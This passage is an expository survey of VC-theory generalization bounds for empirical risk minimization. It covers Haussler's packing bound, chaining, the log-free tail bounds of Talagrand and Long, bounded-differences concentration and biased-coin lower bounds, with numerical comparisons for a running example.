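With a subsample twice as large, 4d/ε points, at least half the labellings stay distinct on average. The lecture notes *Shallow Packings* prove the bound in this form and compare it with packing in ordinary space. A d-dimensional cube of side n can hold at most on the order of (n/δ)ᵈ points that are all at least δ apart. The same bound holds for labellings from a class of VC dimension d, even though they are points in n dimensions.

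Haussler also showed that the form of his bound is the best possible. Suppose we divide the n points into d blocks of n/d points each, and let the hypotheses apply a separate threshold in each block. This class has VC dimension d and produces more than (n/d)ᵈ labellings. At most (2e(k+d)/d)ᵈ of them differ from a given one on k points or fewer. We can therefore find at least (n/(2e(k+d)))ᵈ labellings that all differ from each other on more than k points, by repeatedly picking one and discarding everything within k points of it.

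The upper and lower bounds differ essentially in the constant inside the d-th power, which is 2e in the upper bound and 1/(2e) in the lower. Haussler left the best value open. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the power widens the gap so much that the lower bound guarantees only about 400 separated labellings, while the upper bound allows 5 × 10¹⁸. Bernard Chazelle later simplified Haussler's proof, and *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a short proof by Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy that recovers the original bound.

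### The mean excess risk and random signs

To use these counts, we first replace the excess risk with a sum of random signs. The decomposition of the excess risk has the last bracket Rₙ(h*) − R(h*), which concerns a fixed hypothesis and has mean zero. For the mean, therefore, nothing needs doubling:

E[ R(ĥ) − L* ] ≤ E sup ( R(h) − Rₙ(h) ).

As in the 1971 proof, we replace R(h) with the error rate R′ₙ(h) on a ghost sample. This can only increase the right-hand side, since the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. Random swaps between the two samples then attach independent signs σᵢ = ±1 to the n differences. Splitting the two samples apart then costs a factor of 2. Write vᵢ = 1 if h errs on training example i and vᵢ = 0 if it does not. The result is

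E[ R(ĥ) − L* ] ≤ 2·E sup (1/n)·Σ σᵢvᵢ,

where the supremum runs over the patterns of errors v = (v₁, …, vₙ) that H produces on the sample. The expectation on the right, without the factor 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the class.

Massart's lemma bounds such an expectation for finitely many vectors. If there are N of them and the average of vᵢ² is at most r² in each, then

E max (1/n)·Σ σᵢvᵢ ≤ r·√(2·ln N/n).

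The proof adapts the union bound to expectations. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the expected maximum is at most the sum, over the N vectors v, of the expectation of exp((λ/n)·Σ σᵢvᵢ), and each expectation is at most exp(λ²r²/(2n)). Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that minimises the bound gives the lemma.

We may subtract 1/2 from every vᵢ, because the signs have mean zero. Then r = 1/2, and applying the lemma to all S(n) patterns at once gives

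E[ R(ĥ) − L* ] ≤ √(2·ln S(n)/n) ≤ √( (2d/n)·ln(en/d) ).

In the running example this is 0.126, the value chaining has to improve on. The logarithm remains because, as before, each of the S(n) patterns counts in full.

### Chaining, step by step

Chaining uses decreasing separations ε₁ > ε₂ > … and, for each εⱼ, a largest εⱼ-separated set Vⱼ of error patterns. Once εⱼ is 1/n or less, Vⱼ contains every pattern, since two different patterns differ at at least one point. A chain links any pattern v to the nearest member of the next coarser set, then links that member to the nearest member of the set after that, and so on down to V₁. This expresses v as a member of V₁ plus a series of corrections.

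The correction between Vⱼ and Vⱼ₋₁ is non-zero on less than a fraction εⱼ₋₁ of the points, so Massart's lemma applies to it with r = √εⱼ₋₁. There is only one such correction for each member of Vⱼ, hence at most M(εⱼ) in all. Adding up the steps, we find that the mean excess risk is at most

√(2·ln M(ε₁)/n) + 2·√ε₁·√(2·ln M(ε₂)/n) + 2·√ε₂·√(2·ln M(ε₃)/n) + …

The finer sets have many more members, but their corrections are small. Each separation is usually taken to be a quarter of the one before, so that its square root halves. With εⱼ = 4⁻ʲ, by Haussler's bound, ln M(εⱼ) is at most ln(e(d+1)) + d·ln(2e·4ʲ), which grows by d·ln 4 at each step. The square root of the logarithm therefore grows roughly like √(dj), while the factor in front of it halves at each step.

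Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, writes out this calculation in general form. Step k contributes at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ·√(d(k+1)/n), and the sum of 2⁻ᵏ·√(k+1) over all k from 0 upwards is finite, about 2.7. The mean excess risk is therefore at most

C·√(d/n)

for a constant C that depends on neither n nor d nor the distribution. The mean of the uniform deviation has a bound of the same order. It involves absolute values, which at most double the number of vectors at each step.

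The running example has seven steps, which contribute 0.083, 0.098, 0.056, 0.031, 0.017, 0.009 and 0.005, for a total of 0.30. With more data the chain grows longer, but the added steps contribute too little to reintroduce the logarithm.

A constant multiple of d/ε² examples is therefore enough to bring the mean uniform deviation down to ε. The 1971 inequality required a further factor of order log(1/ε). *Epsilon-Approximations via Chaining* reaches the same sample size without random signs, by setting a separate limit on the deviation at each level. The limit at level i is proportional to ε·√i/2ⁱ, so the limits sum to a constant multiple of ε. The number of corrections at level i is of order 4 to the power d(i+1), while the probability that a given correction exceeds its limit is exponentially small in iε²n. A union bound within each level therefore suffices once n is a large enough multiple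 of d/ε². Zhang then bounds the tail with the bounded-differences inequality, which shows that the uniform deviation exceeds its mean by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²).

### Dudley's count already suffices

Dudley's count is enough to give the order √(d/n), without Haussler's improvement. It adds a term d·ln ln(2e·4ʲ) to the logarithm of M(εⱼ). This grows far more slowly than the existing term d·j·ln 4, so the sum still converges. In the running example, Rebeschini's explicit version of Dudley's bound raises the total from 0.30 to 0.35. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) also note in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* that Dudley's covering bound and chaining give the right order.

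Chaining and bounds on packing numbers were both available in 1978, but for the next fifteen years researchers kept using the union bound for learning bounds and worked on its exponent. Haussler determined the exact order of the packing numbers, which makes the constants in chaining smaller. He pointed out that this improved some of Talagrand's bounds for empirical processes by a logarithmic factor.

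Chaining still works with much cruder counts than Dudley's. Alon and colleagues study partial hypotheses, which may leave some points without a label. The number of representatives can then be as large as (1/ε) to the power c·d·log(1/ε). Its logarithm grows like d·log²(1/ε), so no analogue of Haussler's bound holds. For real-valued functions they use a covering bound whose logarithm is of order d·log³(e/ε), where d is now a dimension that depends on the scale of approximation. The statistical part of the error is still of order √(d/n), because the lengths of the chaining steps shrink geometrically while the logarithm of the count grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps.

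### What the constants are worth

Authors who need only the order of the bound seldom try to make C small. Mathiasen and colleagues study a learner that does better than ERM when L* is small. They follow a chaining proof by Devroye and Lugosi, keep track of the constants, and find that the expected supremum of the signed sum is at most 60·√(dn) when the labels are −1 and +1. In the notation used here, the mean excess risk is at most 60·√(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this bound is 1.9, which is uninformative because excess risk cannot exceed 1.

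*Bounding the Expectation of the Supremum of an Empirical Process* (Baraud, 2014) gives a smaller constant. Baraud designed his bounds for functions of small variance, but they also cover the general case, where the mean uniform deviation is at most 10·√5·√(d/n), about 22.4·√(d/n). In the running example, this bound is 0.71.

Textbooks usually replace chaining's sum over steps with an integral over all distances. Kakade proves this form with the constant 12, and Rebeschini's version stops the integral at half the length of the longest vector. Inserting Haussler's bound for d = 10 gives 15.5·√(d/n), or 0.49. The direct sum gives a still smaller bound, 0.30, mainly because it counts one correction for each member of the finer set, whereas the textbook proofs count all pairs from two neighbouring sets.

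Even 0.30 is more than twice the 0.126 from the union bound. Much of the excess arises because the separation is traditionally divided by four at each step, so several steps add nearly equal amounts to the bound. We can start with a finer first set, at ε₁ = 0.003, and make each later separation the square of the one before. In the running example, the first step then adds 0.125, nearly as much as the whole union bound, but all later steps together add only 0.02. For d = 10 this gives a bound of 4.6·√(d/n) for every n. The same separations give a constant below 5 for every VC dimension.

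| Method | Bound on the mean excess risk for d = 10 | Value at n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massart's lemma for all S(n) patterns | √(2·ln(en/d))·√(d/n) | 0.126 |
| Chaining, constant from Mathiasen and colleagues | 60·√(d/n) | 1.9 |
| Chaining, constant from Baraud | 22.4·√(d/n) | 0.71 |
| Textbook integral with Haussler's bound | 15.5·√(d/n) | 0.49 |
| Direct sum, each separation a quarter of the last | 9.6·√(d/n) | 0.30 |
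| Direct sum, each separation the square of the last | 4.6·√(d/n) | 0.145 |

Removing the logarithm gains nothing at a thousand examples per unit of VC dimension, where the factor it contributes, √(2·ln(en/d)), is only 4.0. This factor grows so slowly that the sample size at which chaining starts to beat the union bound depends heavily on the constant in the chaining bound. With the constant 4.6 and d = 10, chaining overtakes the union bound at about 130,000 examples, and at ten million examples it gives 0.0046 instead of 0.0054. With Baraud's constant the ratio n/d would have to exceed 10¹⁰⁸ for chaining to give the smaller bound, and with the constant 60 it would have to exceed 10⁷⁸¹.

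## Talagrand and Long, 1994 to 1999: the log-free tail bound

Chaining bounds the mean excess risk by a constant multiple of √(d/n), but a bound on the mean constrains the tail only weakly. The 1971 inequality controls the tail, but its factor S(2n) grows with n, which reintroduces the logarithm.

Measuring the uniform deviation in units of 1/√n, with t = √n·ε, shows what a tail bound without the logarithm should look like. The term exp(−2nε²) becomes exp(−2t²). For a single hypothesis, the probability that √n·|R(h) − Rₙ(h)| exceeds t hardly depends on n once n is large. However, the factor (2en/d)ᵈ in the 1971 inequality grows without limit as n increases with t fixed. Vayatis and Azencott apply this test to eight bounds. They write each bound as a power of nε² times an exponential, and check whether the remaining factor stays bounded as ε tends to zero. Only two of the eight pass, one by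 Kenneth Alexander from 1984 and one by Michel Talagrand from 1994.

### From Alexander's bound to Talagrand's

Alexander's inequality holds for nε² ≥ 64:

P( sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 16·(nε²)²⁰⁴⁸ᵈ·exp(−2nε²).

The exponent is as good as Hoeffding's, and n appears only through nε². But the power 2,048·d makes the bound useless for samples of ordinary size. For d = 10, the right-hand side falls below 5 per cent only when nε² reaches about 120,000. The inequality therefore guarantees nothing with 10,000 examples, and we would need 48 million to keep the uniform deviation within 0.05 at that confidence level.

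Talagrand (1994), in *Sharper Bounds for Gaussian and Empirical Processes*, reduced the power to d − 1/2. The theorem concerns classes with polynomial covering numbers. For such a class, (K/λ)ᵛ representatives are enough to have one within distance λ of every member, for every λ between 0 and 1 and every distribution. By Haussler's packing bound, a class of VC dimension d satisfies this condition with v = d. For these classes the theorem gives

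P( √n·sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > t ) ≤ (C/t)·(C·t²/d)ᵈ·exp(−2t²),

where C is a universal constant and t is at least some constant multiple of √d. Vayatis and Azencott quote the bound as K(d)·(nε²)ᵈ⁻¹ᐟ²·exp(−2nε²), with no lower limit on nε². It cannot hold without one, because the right-hand side tends to zero as ε does, while the probability of a deviation above ε generally tends to one.

The division by d inside the bracket matters. The inequality ln x ≤ αx + ln(1/α) − 1, with x = Ct²/d and α = 1/C, gives

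(C·t²/d)ᵈ ≤ (C/e)ᵈ·exp(t²).

Half of the exponent therefore offsets the whole polynomial factor, leaving at most (C/t)·(C/e)ᵈ·exp(−t²). A t² of order d + ln(1/δ) is enough to reduce this to δ. If the factor were t²ᵈ, without the division by dᵈ, t² would have to be of order d·ln d when d is large.

### The method in outline

Vayatis and Azencott sketch a simplified proof that uses Talagrand's techniques. They first choose representative hypotheses so that every hypothesis has errors that differ from some representative's with probability at most λ = 1/(nε²). By Haussler's bound, e(d+1)·(2e·nε²)ᵈ representatives are enough. This number depends on n only through nε².

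They then allot nearly all of the permitted deviation ε to the representatives, and a union bound over the representatives gives a polynomial in nε² times almost the full exponential. The small remainder must cover the difference between each hypothesis and its representative, and these differences have small variance within each group. The proof attaches random signs to them, bounds the median of their supremum by chaining, and shows that the supremum rarely goes far above its median.

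For d = 10 and nε² = 29, there are at most about 3 × 10²³ representatives, however large the sample. If the differences within groups could be ignored, the union bound over the representatives would give a failure probability below 5 per cent. At n = 10,000 this would mean a uniform deviation of 0.054 and an excess risk of 0.11. But the differences can't be ignored, and Talagrand's theorem leaves C unspecified, so it gives no numerical bound for the running example.

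The simplified proof loses an arbitrarily small fraction of the exponent and gives the power d instead of d − 1/2. Vayatis and Azencott expect that a cleverer partition of the class would recover the power d − 1/2. Talagrand's theorem has that power and the full exponent 2t².

### Why the exponent cannot be larger

A single event of probability 1/2 is enough to show that no bound of this kind can have an exponent above 2t². The frequency of the event in n trials has variance 1/(4n). By the central limit theorem, √n times its deviation from 1/2 is approximately normal with variance 1/4 when n is large. The probability that it exceeds t in absolute value is then about

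(0.4/t)·exp(−2t²)

for large t. If a bound had the exponent γt² with γ > 2, it would eventually fall below this probability, whatever polynomial stood in front. The example applies to every hypothesis class. If the labels are fair coin flips, independent of the objects, every hypothesis has risk 1/2.

The worst case is p = 1/2, because an event of any other probability p has an empirical frequency with smaller variance, p(1−p)/n, and the normal approximation to its tail has a larger exponent, t²/(2p(1−p)).

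The power of t is also right, at least for d = 1. Suppose the hypotheses are thresholds on a line and the labels are coin flips. All the thresholds have risk 1/2, and those far apart have different errors, so there are many chances for a large deviation. A theorem of James Pickands on Gaussian processes gives a limiting tail of about 3.2·t·exp(−2t²) for large t, where the power of t is 1, which equals 2d − 1 for d = 1.

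### Long and the drifting distribution

Philip Long reached the log-free bound while studying a different problem, learning from examples whose distribution slowly changes (*The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, 1999). More examples help such a learner, but the older ones come from a distribution that no longer applies.

Suppose that the probability of any event changes by at most γ from one example to the next. If a learner runs ERM on the last m examples, some of them come from distributions that differ from the current one by up to mγ, which adds an error of order mγ. Without drift, suppose m = C·d/ε² examples are enough for an excess risk of ε. With drift, the excess risk is still of order ε as long as γ is at most of order ε/m, which is ε³/(C·d). If m needs an extra factor of log(1/ε), the largest allowable γ is smaller by the same factor.

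Rakesh Barve and Long had left this gap in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996). They showed that drift of order ε³/(d·log(1/ε)) is slow enough for learning, and that no learner can tolerate drift faster than order ε³/d. Long closed the gap in the 1999 paper, first presented at a conference in 1998. The paper also gives a relatively simple proof that, without drift, ERM needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

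The proof combines the ghost sample with chaining. (The constants below are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not Long's.) The training and ghost examples are paired, and a coin toss for each pair decides which example belongs to which sample. As in 1971, it is enough to bound the probability that some hypothesis then has error rates on the two samples that differ by more than ε/2.

We replace the 1971 union bound over all patterns of errors on the 2n points with a chain whose separations are 4⁻ʲ. The chain starts from the pattern with no errors, which contributes nothing to the difference between the samples. The correction at level j changes at most a fraction 4⁻⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ of the points.

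Each level gets its own share of the permitted difference ε/2. Let the share of level j be

tⱼ = ε·√j/(2.7·2ʲ).

These shares add up to slightly less than ε/2, so if every correction stays within its share, no hypothesis can exceed the total. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given correction at level j exceeds its share with probability at most

2·exp(−n·tⱼ²·4ʲ/32) ≤ 2·exp(−j·nε²/234).

Haussler's bound limits the number of corrections at level j to e(d+1)·(2e·4ʲ)ᵈ, which is at most e·exp(3.78·d·j). The probability that any correction at this level fails is therefore at most

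2e·exp( −j·(nε²/234 − 3.78·d) ).

Once nε² exceeds a large enough multiple of d, these probabilities shrink geometrically from level to level. Adding them up and including the factor 2 from the ghost sample, we get

P( sup |R(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε ) ≤ 22·exp( 3.78·d − nε²/234 ).

It follows that (234/ε²)·(3.78·d + ln(22/δ)) examples are enough for a uniform deviation of at most ε. The order is right, but the constant is very large. In the running example, the bound on the uniform deviation is 1.01, which guarantees nothing. For d = 10 and δ = 5 per cent, the 1971 inequality gives the smaller bound until there are about 10⁵⁵ examples per unit of VC dimension.

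The proof is useful for the drift problem because it allows different pairs to have different distributions, as long as each ghost example has the same distribution as its training partner. The same argument holds when R(h) is replaced by the average risk over the n distributions.

### The modern route: bound the mean, then the distance from it

A shorter proof treats the mean and the fluctuations separately. For the fluctuations it uses the bounded-differences inequality, which Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. Let f be a function of n independent inputs, and suppose that changing only the i-th input never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then

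P( f − E f ≥ s ) ≤ exp( −2s²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

Hoeffding's inequality is the special case in which f is an average. In the general proof, we reveal the inputs one at a time and track the expected value of f given the inputs seen so far. Revealing the i-th input can move this expected value only within an interval of length cᵢ. By a lemma of Hoeffding, this step multiplies the expectation of exp(λ(f − E f)) by at most exp(λ²cᵢ²/8). Multiplying these factors over all n steps and choosing the best λ gives the inequality. The inequality does not depend on how complicated f is, so f may be a supremum over infinitely many hypotheses.

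Replacing one example changes every empirical risk, and therefore the uniform deviation, by at most 1/n. The probability that the uniform deviation exceeds its mean by at least s is therefore at most exp(−2ns²). Zhang uses this bound to derive the sample size for ERM. The excess risk is at most u with probability at least 1 − δ if n is large enough that the mean uniform deviation is at most u/4 and exp(−nu²/8) is at most δ.

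We can avoid doubling the mean by applying the inequality to a quantity closer to the excess risk. Let

G = sup [ (R(h) − L*) − (Rₙ(h) − Rₙ(h*)) ].

For h = ĥ the second bracket is never positive, so the excess risk of ERM is at most G. As before, the terms with h* together have mean zero, so G has the same mean as sup (R(h) − Rₙ(h)). One example changes G by at most 2/n. With the chaining constant 5, which is large enough for every d, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

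R(ĥ) − L* ≤ 5·√(d/n) + √( 2·ln(1/δ)/n ).

The VC dimension and the failure probability are now in separate terms. In the running example the second term is 0.024. The first can be any valid bound on the mean, and the smallest at this sample size is still 0.126, from Massart's lemma. This gives u = 0.15, which is smaller than the value from any of the inequalities published before 1994. Lowering δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises u by only 0.013.

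Bartlett and Mendelson showed in 2002 how to use the sample to improve the first ingredient. They bounded the Gaussian complexity, which uses normally distributed weights instead of the random signs, by a constant multiple of √(d/n), where d is the size of the largest set of sample points that H shatters. This d can be smaller than the VC dimension of H, for instance if all the sampled objects lie on one line.

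For very small probabilities, Talagrand's 1994 theorem is still stronger than the modern route through the bounded-differences inequality. Let m be the mean of √n times the uniform deviation; m is at most of order √d. For t above m, the inequality bounds the probability that √n times the uniform deviation exceeds t by exp(−2(t − m)²). This equals exp(−2t²) times exp(4mt − 2m²), a factor that grows exponentially in t, whereas the corresponding factor in Talagrand's bound grows only like t²ᵈ⁻¹.

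### Talagrand's other inequality

In 1996 Talagrand published a second result about such suprema, now known as Talagrand's concentration inequality. It is easy to confuse with the theorem of 1994, but it resembles the bounded-differences inequality in that it bounds only the distance between a supremum and its mean. Its advantage is that it takes the variance of the functions into account. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Talagrand's concentration inequality for empirical processes* proves, Z is the supremum of |Σ f(xᵢ)| over a class of functions with values between a and b. For every x > 0, Z is at most

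E Z + 4·√(x·E V) + 2(b − a)·x,

except with probability 4e·exp(−x/4) + 4·2⁻ˣ. Here V is the supremum of Σ (f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ))², where the x′ᵢ form a ghost sample. The middle term corresponds to normal fluctuations and the last to rare large ones, as in Bernstein's inequality for a single average.

When the variance is not small, the bounded-differences inequality does better than Talagrand's. In the running example, if we know only that E V is at most n, the last two terms of Talagrand's inequality come to 0.19 per training example, compared with 0.012 from bounded differences. Talagrand's version becomes useful when the relevant hypotheses rarely err, or rarely disagree with the best one.

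Major (2022), in *Sharp tail distribution estimates for the supremum of a class of sums*, explains that a concentration inequality shows the supremum is likely to be near its mean, but the mean is generally unknown, so a usable tail bound also requires a separate estimate of it. Major gives explicit tail bounds for classes with polynomial covering numbers, which include VC classes. If every function in the class has mean zero, absolute value at most 1 and variance at most σ², then for v in a certain range, the supremum of the sums divided by √n is at least v with probability at most C·exp(−αv²/σ²), where C and α are universal constants.

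Apart from the constants, this is the tail of a single sum with variance σ². But for σ near 1, the bound holds only when v is at least of order d³ᐟ⁴, whereas Talagrand's 1994 theorem requires only order √d.

### The bound in its final form

The textbook *Neural Network Learning* (1999) by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett contains the log-free bound as Theorem 4.9. Kontorovich and Pinelis restate it in one line. There is a universal constant c such that, for every distribution, every sample size n, every class of VC dimension d and every u ≥ 0,

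P( R(ĥ) − L* ≥ c·u ) ≤ exp( −(nu² − d)₊ ),

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. They call the result highly non-trivial and name Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Talagrand, Haussler and Long as the authors of the main steps towards it.

The bound behaves differently in three ranges of u.

- For u ≤ √(d/n), the exponent is zero and the bound is 1. It does not exclude an excess risk of up to c·√(d/n) on every sample.
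- Just above √(d/n), the bound falls quickly. It reaches 5 per cent when nu² = d + 3, and exp(−d) when nu² = 2d. For d = 10 the latter is about 1 in 22,000.
- For nu² ≥ 2d, the exponent is at least nu²/2, and the bound is at most exp(−nu²/2). The VC dimension no longer matters, and the tail has the same form as Hoeffding's bound for a single hypothesis, apart from the constant.

Integrating the tail gives back the bound on the mean. Up to u = √(d/n) the probability is at most 1, and this range contributes c·√(d/n). Beyond it, we write u = √(d/n) + s. Then nu² − d is at least 2s·√(nd), so the rest of the integral is at most c/(2·√(nd)). Together,

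E[ R(ĥ) − L* ] ≤ c·√(d/n)·( 1 + 1/(2d) ).

The tail bound thus contains the result of chaining, with a constant that is at most half as large again.

Kontorovich and Pinelis give no value for c. The proof with the ghost sample and chaining, with the constants above, gives about 80. The modern route does much better. Let x = nu² − d be positive. With failure probability exp(−x), the excess risk is below 5·√(d/n) + √(2x/n), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

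√(25 + 2)·√((d + x)/n) = √27·u.

So c = 5.2 is large enough, and 27·(d + ln(1/δ))/u² examples guarantee an excess risk of at most u with probability 1 − δ. For d = 10, u = 0.1 and δ = 5 per cent, this is about 35,000 examples, compared with 408,000 under the 1971 inequality and 42,000 under the inequality of Parrondo and Van den Broeck. Halving u now takes exactly four times as many examples.

The following table compares the bounds for d = 10 and δ = 5 per cent. Those for the uniform deviation are doubled.

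| Bound | u at n = 10,000 | u at n = 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971 | 0.54 | 0.023 |
| Alexander, 1984 | above 1 (no guarantee) | 0.22 |
| Ghost sample with chaining, constants as above | above 1 (no guarantee) | 0.064 |
| Mean from Massart's lemma, plus bounded differences | 0.15 | 0.0062 |
| Mean from chaining, plus bounded differences | 0.17 | 0.0054 |
| Final form with c = 5.2 | 0.19 | 0.0059 |

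With 10,000 examples, the tightest bound still has a logarithm in its estimate of the mean, but with ten million, the log-free bounds are slightly tighter.

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) still described the best bounds for ERM in the agnostic setting as having the form c₁·(nε²)^(c₂·d)·exp(−2nε²). The final form gives up the exact exponent but is much easier to use, because one can solve it for n or u by hand. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, credit the sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/u² to Haussler (1992). They add that no learner can improve on this order in the agnostic setting, even one that may output a classifier outside H.

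## Lower bounds from biased coins, 1989 to 1999: no learner can do better in order

On the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/u² examples are enough for ERM to keep its excess risk below u with probability 1 − δ. A sharper analysis or a better learner might still lower this order. To rule out both, one has to find distributions on which every learner, given far fewer examples, often ends up more than u worse than the best hypothesis. It suffices to use distributions on a few points, where the label of each point is decided by flipping a slightly biased coin.

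### For every learner, some bad distribution

No single distribution is hard for every learner, because a learner that ignores the sample and always returns the best hypothesis for that distribution has no excess risk on it. A lower bound therefore has to let the distribution depend on the learner. For every class of VC dimension d and every learner, it should give a distribution for which the tail probability at u is at least δ.

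Averaging avoids the hopeless task of finding a bad distribution for each learner separately. One fixes a finite family of distributions, draws one at random, and computes an arbitrary learner's tail probability averaged over the draw. Some distribution in the family must be at least as bad for this learner as the average. Antos and Lugosi observe that essentially all the minimax lower bounds they know are based on this fact.

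Averaging also helps because, once the distribution is random, there is a best learner and we can work out what it does. For the families below, it guesses whichever distribution makes the sample more probable. A lower bound for that learner then holds for all others, including randomised learners, which only choose at random among fixed rules, none of which beats the best one.

### One coin

If H contains at least two hypotheses, two of them disagree on some object x. Let every example consist of x and a label that is 1 with probability (1+b)/2 (a coin of bias +b) or (1−b)/2 (a coin of bias −b). Predicting the more likely label has risk (1−b)/2, and predicting the other has risk (1+b)/2, so a wrong guess about the sign of the bias raises the risk by b.

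The learner sees n flips. If k of them are 1, the sample is ((1+b)/(1−b))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ times as probable under bias +b as under bias −b. When both signs are equally likely beforehand, no rule for guessing the sign errs less often on average than a majority vote. ERM returns the majority label, so on this problem it is as good as any learner.

Under bias +b, the number of ones minus the number of zeros has mean nb and a standard deviation just below √n. The vote goes wrong when chance moves this difference about b√n standard deviations below its mean. For a standard normal variable Z, when b is small, this has probability of about

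P(Z > b√n) ≈ (0.4/(b√n))·exp(−nb²/2),

where the second form is accurate for large b√n. Hoeffding's inequality confirms that the probability is never above exp(−nb²/2). With n = 10,000 and b = 0.0164, the vote is wrong on 5 per cent of samples. Whatever the learner, one of the two coins with this bias thus produces an excess risk of 0.0164 on at least one sample in twenty.

In *Neural Network Learning*, Anthony and Bartlett replace the approximation with an inequality. Slud's inequality bounds a binomial tail from below by a normal one, and the normal tail P(Z ≥ β) is at least ½·(1 − √(1 − exp(−β²))). For even n, the average probability of a wrong guess is therefore at least

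¼·( 1 − √(1 − exp(−nb²/(1−b²))) ).

The factor is ¼ rather than ½ because they keep only one of the two signs in the average. Setting b = u and solving for n, one finds that a learner with failure probability δ < 1/4 needs at least about

n ≥ ((1−u²)/u²)·ln( 1/(8δ(1−2δ)) )

examples. This is the log(1/δ)/u² part of the requirement, and it applies to every class with at least two hypotheses.

For u = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 per cent, the formula gives a lower bound of about 48,000 examples. By the normal approximation, the majority vote needs 95,500, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 138,000 are enough. The formula's figure is too low by a factor that approaches two as δ shrinks, because its bound on the normal tail contains exp(−β²) instead of exp(−β²/2). In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use the shorter expression ½·ln(1/(4δ))/u², which gives 28,000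 here.

### The exponent nu²/2

The coin also settles how fast the tail of ERM falls for large deviations. Since the excess risk is at most twice the uniform deviation, we can put t = √n·u/2 in Talagrand's theorem of 1994 and get

P( R(ĥ) − L* > u ) ≤ (2C/(u√n))·(C·nu²/(4d))ᵈ·exp(−nu²/2).

A coin with a bias just above u gives a lower bound of about (0.4/(u√n))·exp(−nu²/2), which has the same exponent as the upper bound. The logarithms of the two bounds differ by d·ln(nu²/d), apart from a constant multiple of d. When nu² is much larger than this difference, the term nu²/2 dominates both logarithms. For d = 10, ten million examples and u = 0.01, nu²/2 is 500 and d·ln(nu²/d) is about 46.

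The agreement holds only for small u. The exact rate at which the majority vote improves is (n/2)·ln(1/(1−u²)), which exceeds nu²/2 by 0.5 per cent at u = 0.1 and by 15 per cent at u = 0.5.

The exponents agree because, with one coin, bounding the excess risk by twice the uniform deviation is tight. Exactly one of the two possible predictions is wrong on each flip, so when the empirical risk of one is too high, that of the other is too low by the same amount. If the flips come out even, each empirical risk is off by b/2, which is the smallest deviation at which ERM can choose the worse prediction, whose excess risk is b.

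The coin example also rules out the factor exp(−2nε²) for an excess risk of ε, whatever power of nε² multiplies it. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) gives this factor, but the exponent 2nε² applies to the uniform deviation.

The final form of the upper bound is much looser in this range. With c = 5.2, its exponent for an excess risk of u is only about nu²/27. The bound proved through bounded differences has the right constant, because the one-coin lower bound approaches that bound's second term, √(2·ln(1/δ)/n), as δ shrinks.

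### Independent coins at d points

When d is large, a single coin gives only a weak bound for moderate u. At u = √(d/n) its tail probability is below exp(−d/2), and for d = 10 it is about 0.0008, whereas the upper bounds allow an excess risk of order √(d/n) on every sample. To tell whether the upper bounds are too pessimistic here, we need distributions that use the VC dimension.

The construction places probability 1/d on each of d points that H shatters, and each point's label comes from its own coin of bias +b or −b. For each of the 2ᵈ patterns of signs, H contains a hypothesis that predicts the more likely label at all d points, because it shatters them. This hypothesis has risk (1−b)/2. A classifier that gets the sign wrong at a fraction W of the points has excess risk b·W. Improper learners have no advantage here, since some hypothesis in H already produces each labelling of the d points.

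If we draw the pattern uniformly, the signs are independent. The flips at one point then carry no information about the sign at another, and the learner faces d separate one-coin problems. It has only about ν = n/d flips for each. With b = 1/√ν, the majority vote at each point is wrong with probability of about 0.16, however large n is. The excess risk, averaged over patterns and samples, is therefore about

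0.16·b = 0.16·√(d/n)

for the best learner, and at least this for every other. To keep the mean excess risk below u on all 2ᵈ distributions, a learner needs at least about 0.025·d/u² examples. (A slightly smaller b gives the best constant, whose exact evaluation came later.)

The best learner for a random pattern is again the majority vote at each point, which is what ERM does. Chaining had bounded the mean excess risk of ERM by a constant multiple of √(d/n), so √(d/n) is the right order for the mean. But a lower bound on the mean does not by itself imply a lower bound on the tail, because a few very bad samples could produce the whole mean. The published bounds differ mainly in how they deal with this.

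### From the mean to the tail: 1989 to 1999

The first lower bounds date from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book. For the realizable setting, they showed that the mean risk of every learner is at least (1 − 1/n)·(d−1)/(2en) on some distribution. Their proof uses only fair coins. Suppose d − 1 of the shattered points have probability 1/n each, and fair coin flips fix their labels before sampling begins. The sample misses any given one of them with probability about 1/e. The learner then has no information about that point's label and is wrong half the time. Summing the expected losses over the d − 1 points gives the bound.

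Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove the tail bound for this setting in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989). They give one shattered point probability 1 − 8u and divide the remaining 8u equally among the other d − 1 points. The labels are again chosen by coin flips and then fixed.

- With n = (d−1)/(32u) examples, the sample contains on average (d−1)/4 draws from the rare points. With probability above 7 per cent, at most half of the rare points turn up.
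- On such a sample, the learner is wrong, on average over the labels, on at least a quarter of the rare points, so its mean risk is at least 2u.
- The risk cannot exceed 8u if the learner is right about the common point. If it were above u with probability p, the mean would be at most 8u·p + u·(1−p), so p must be at least 1/7.

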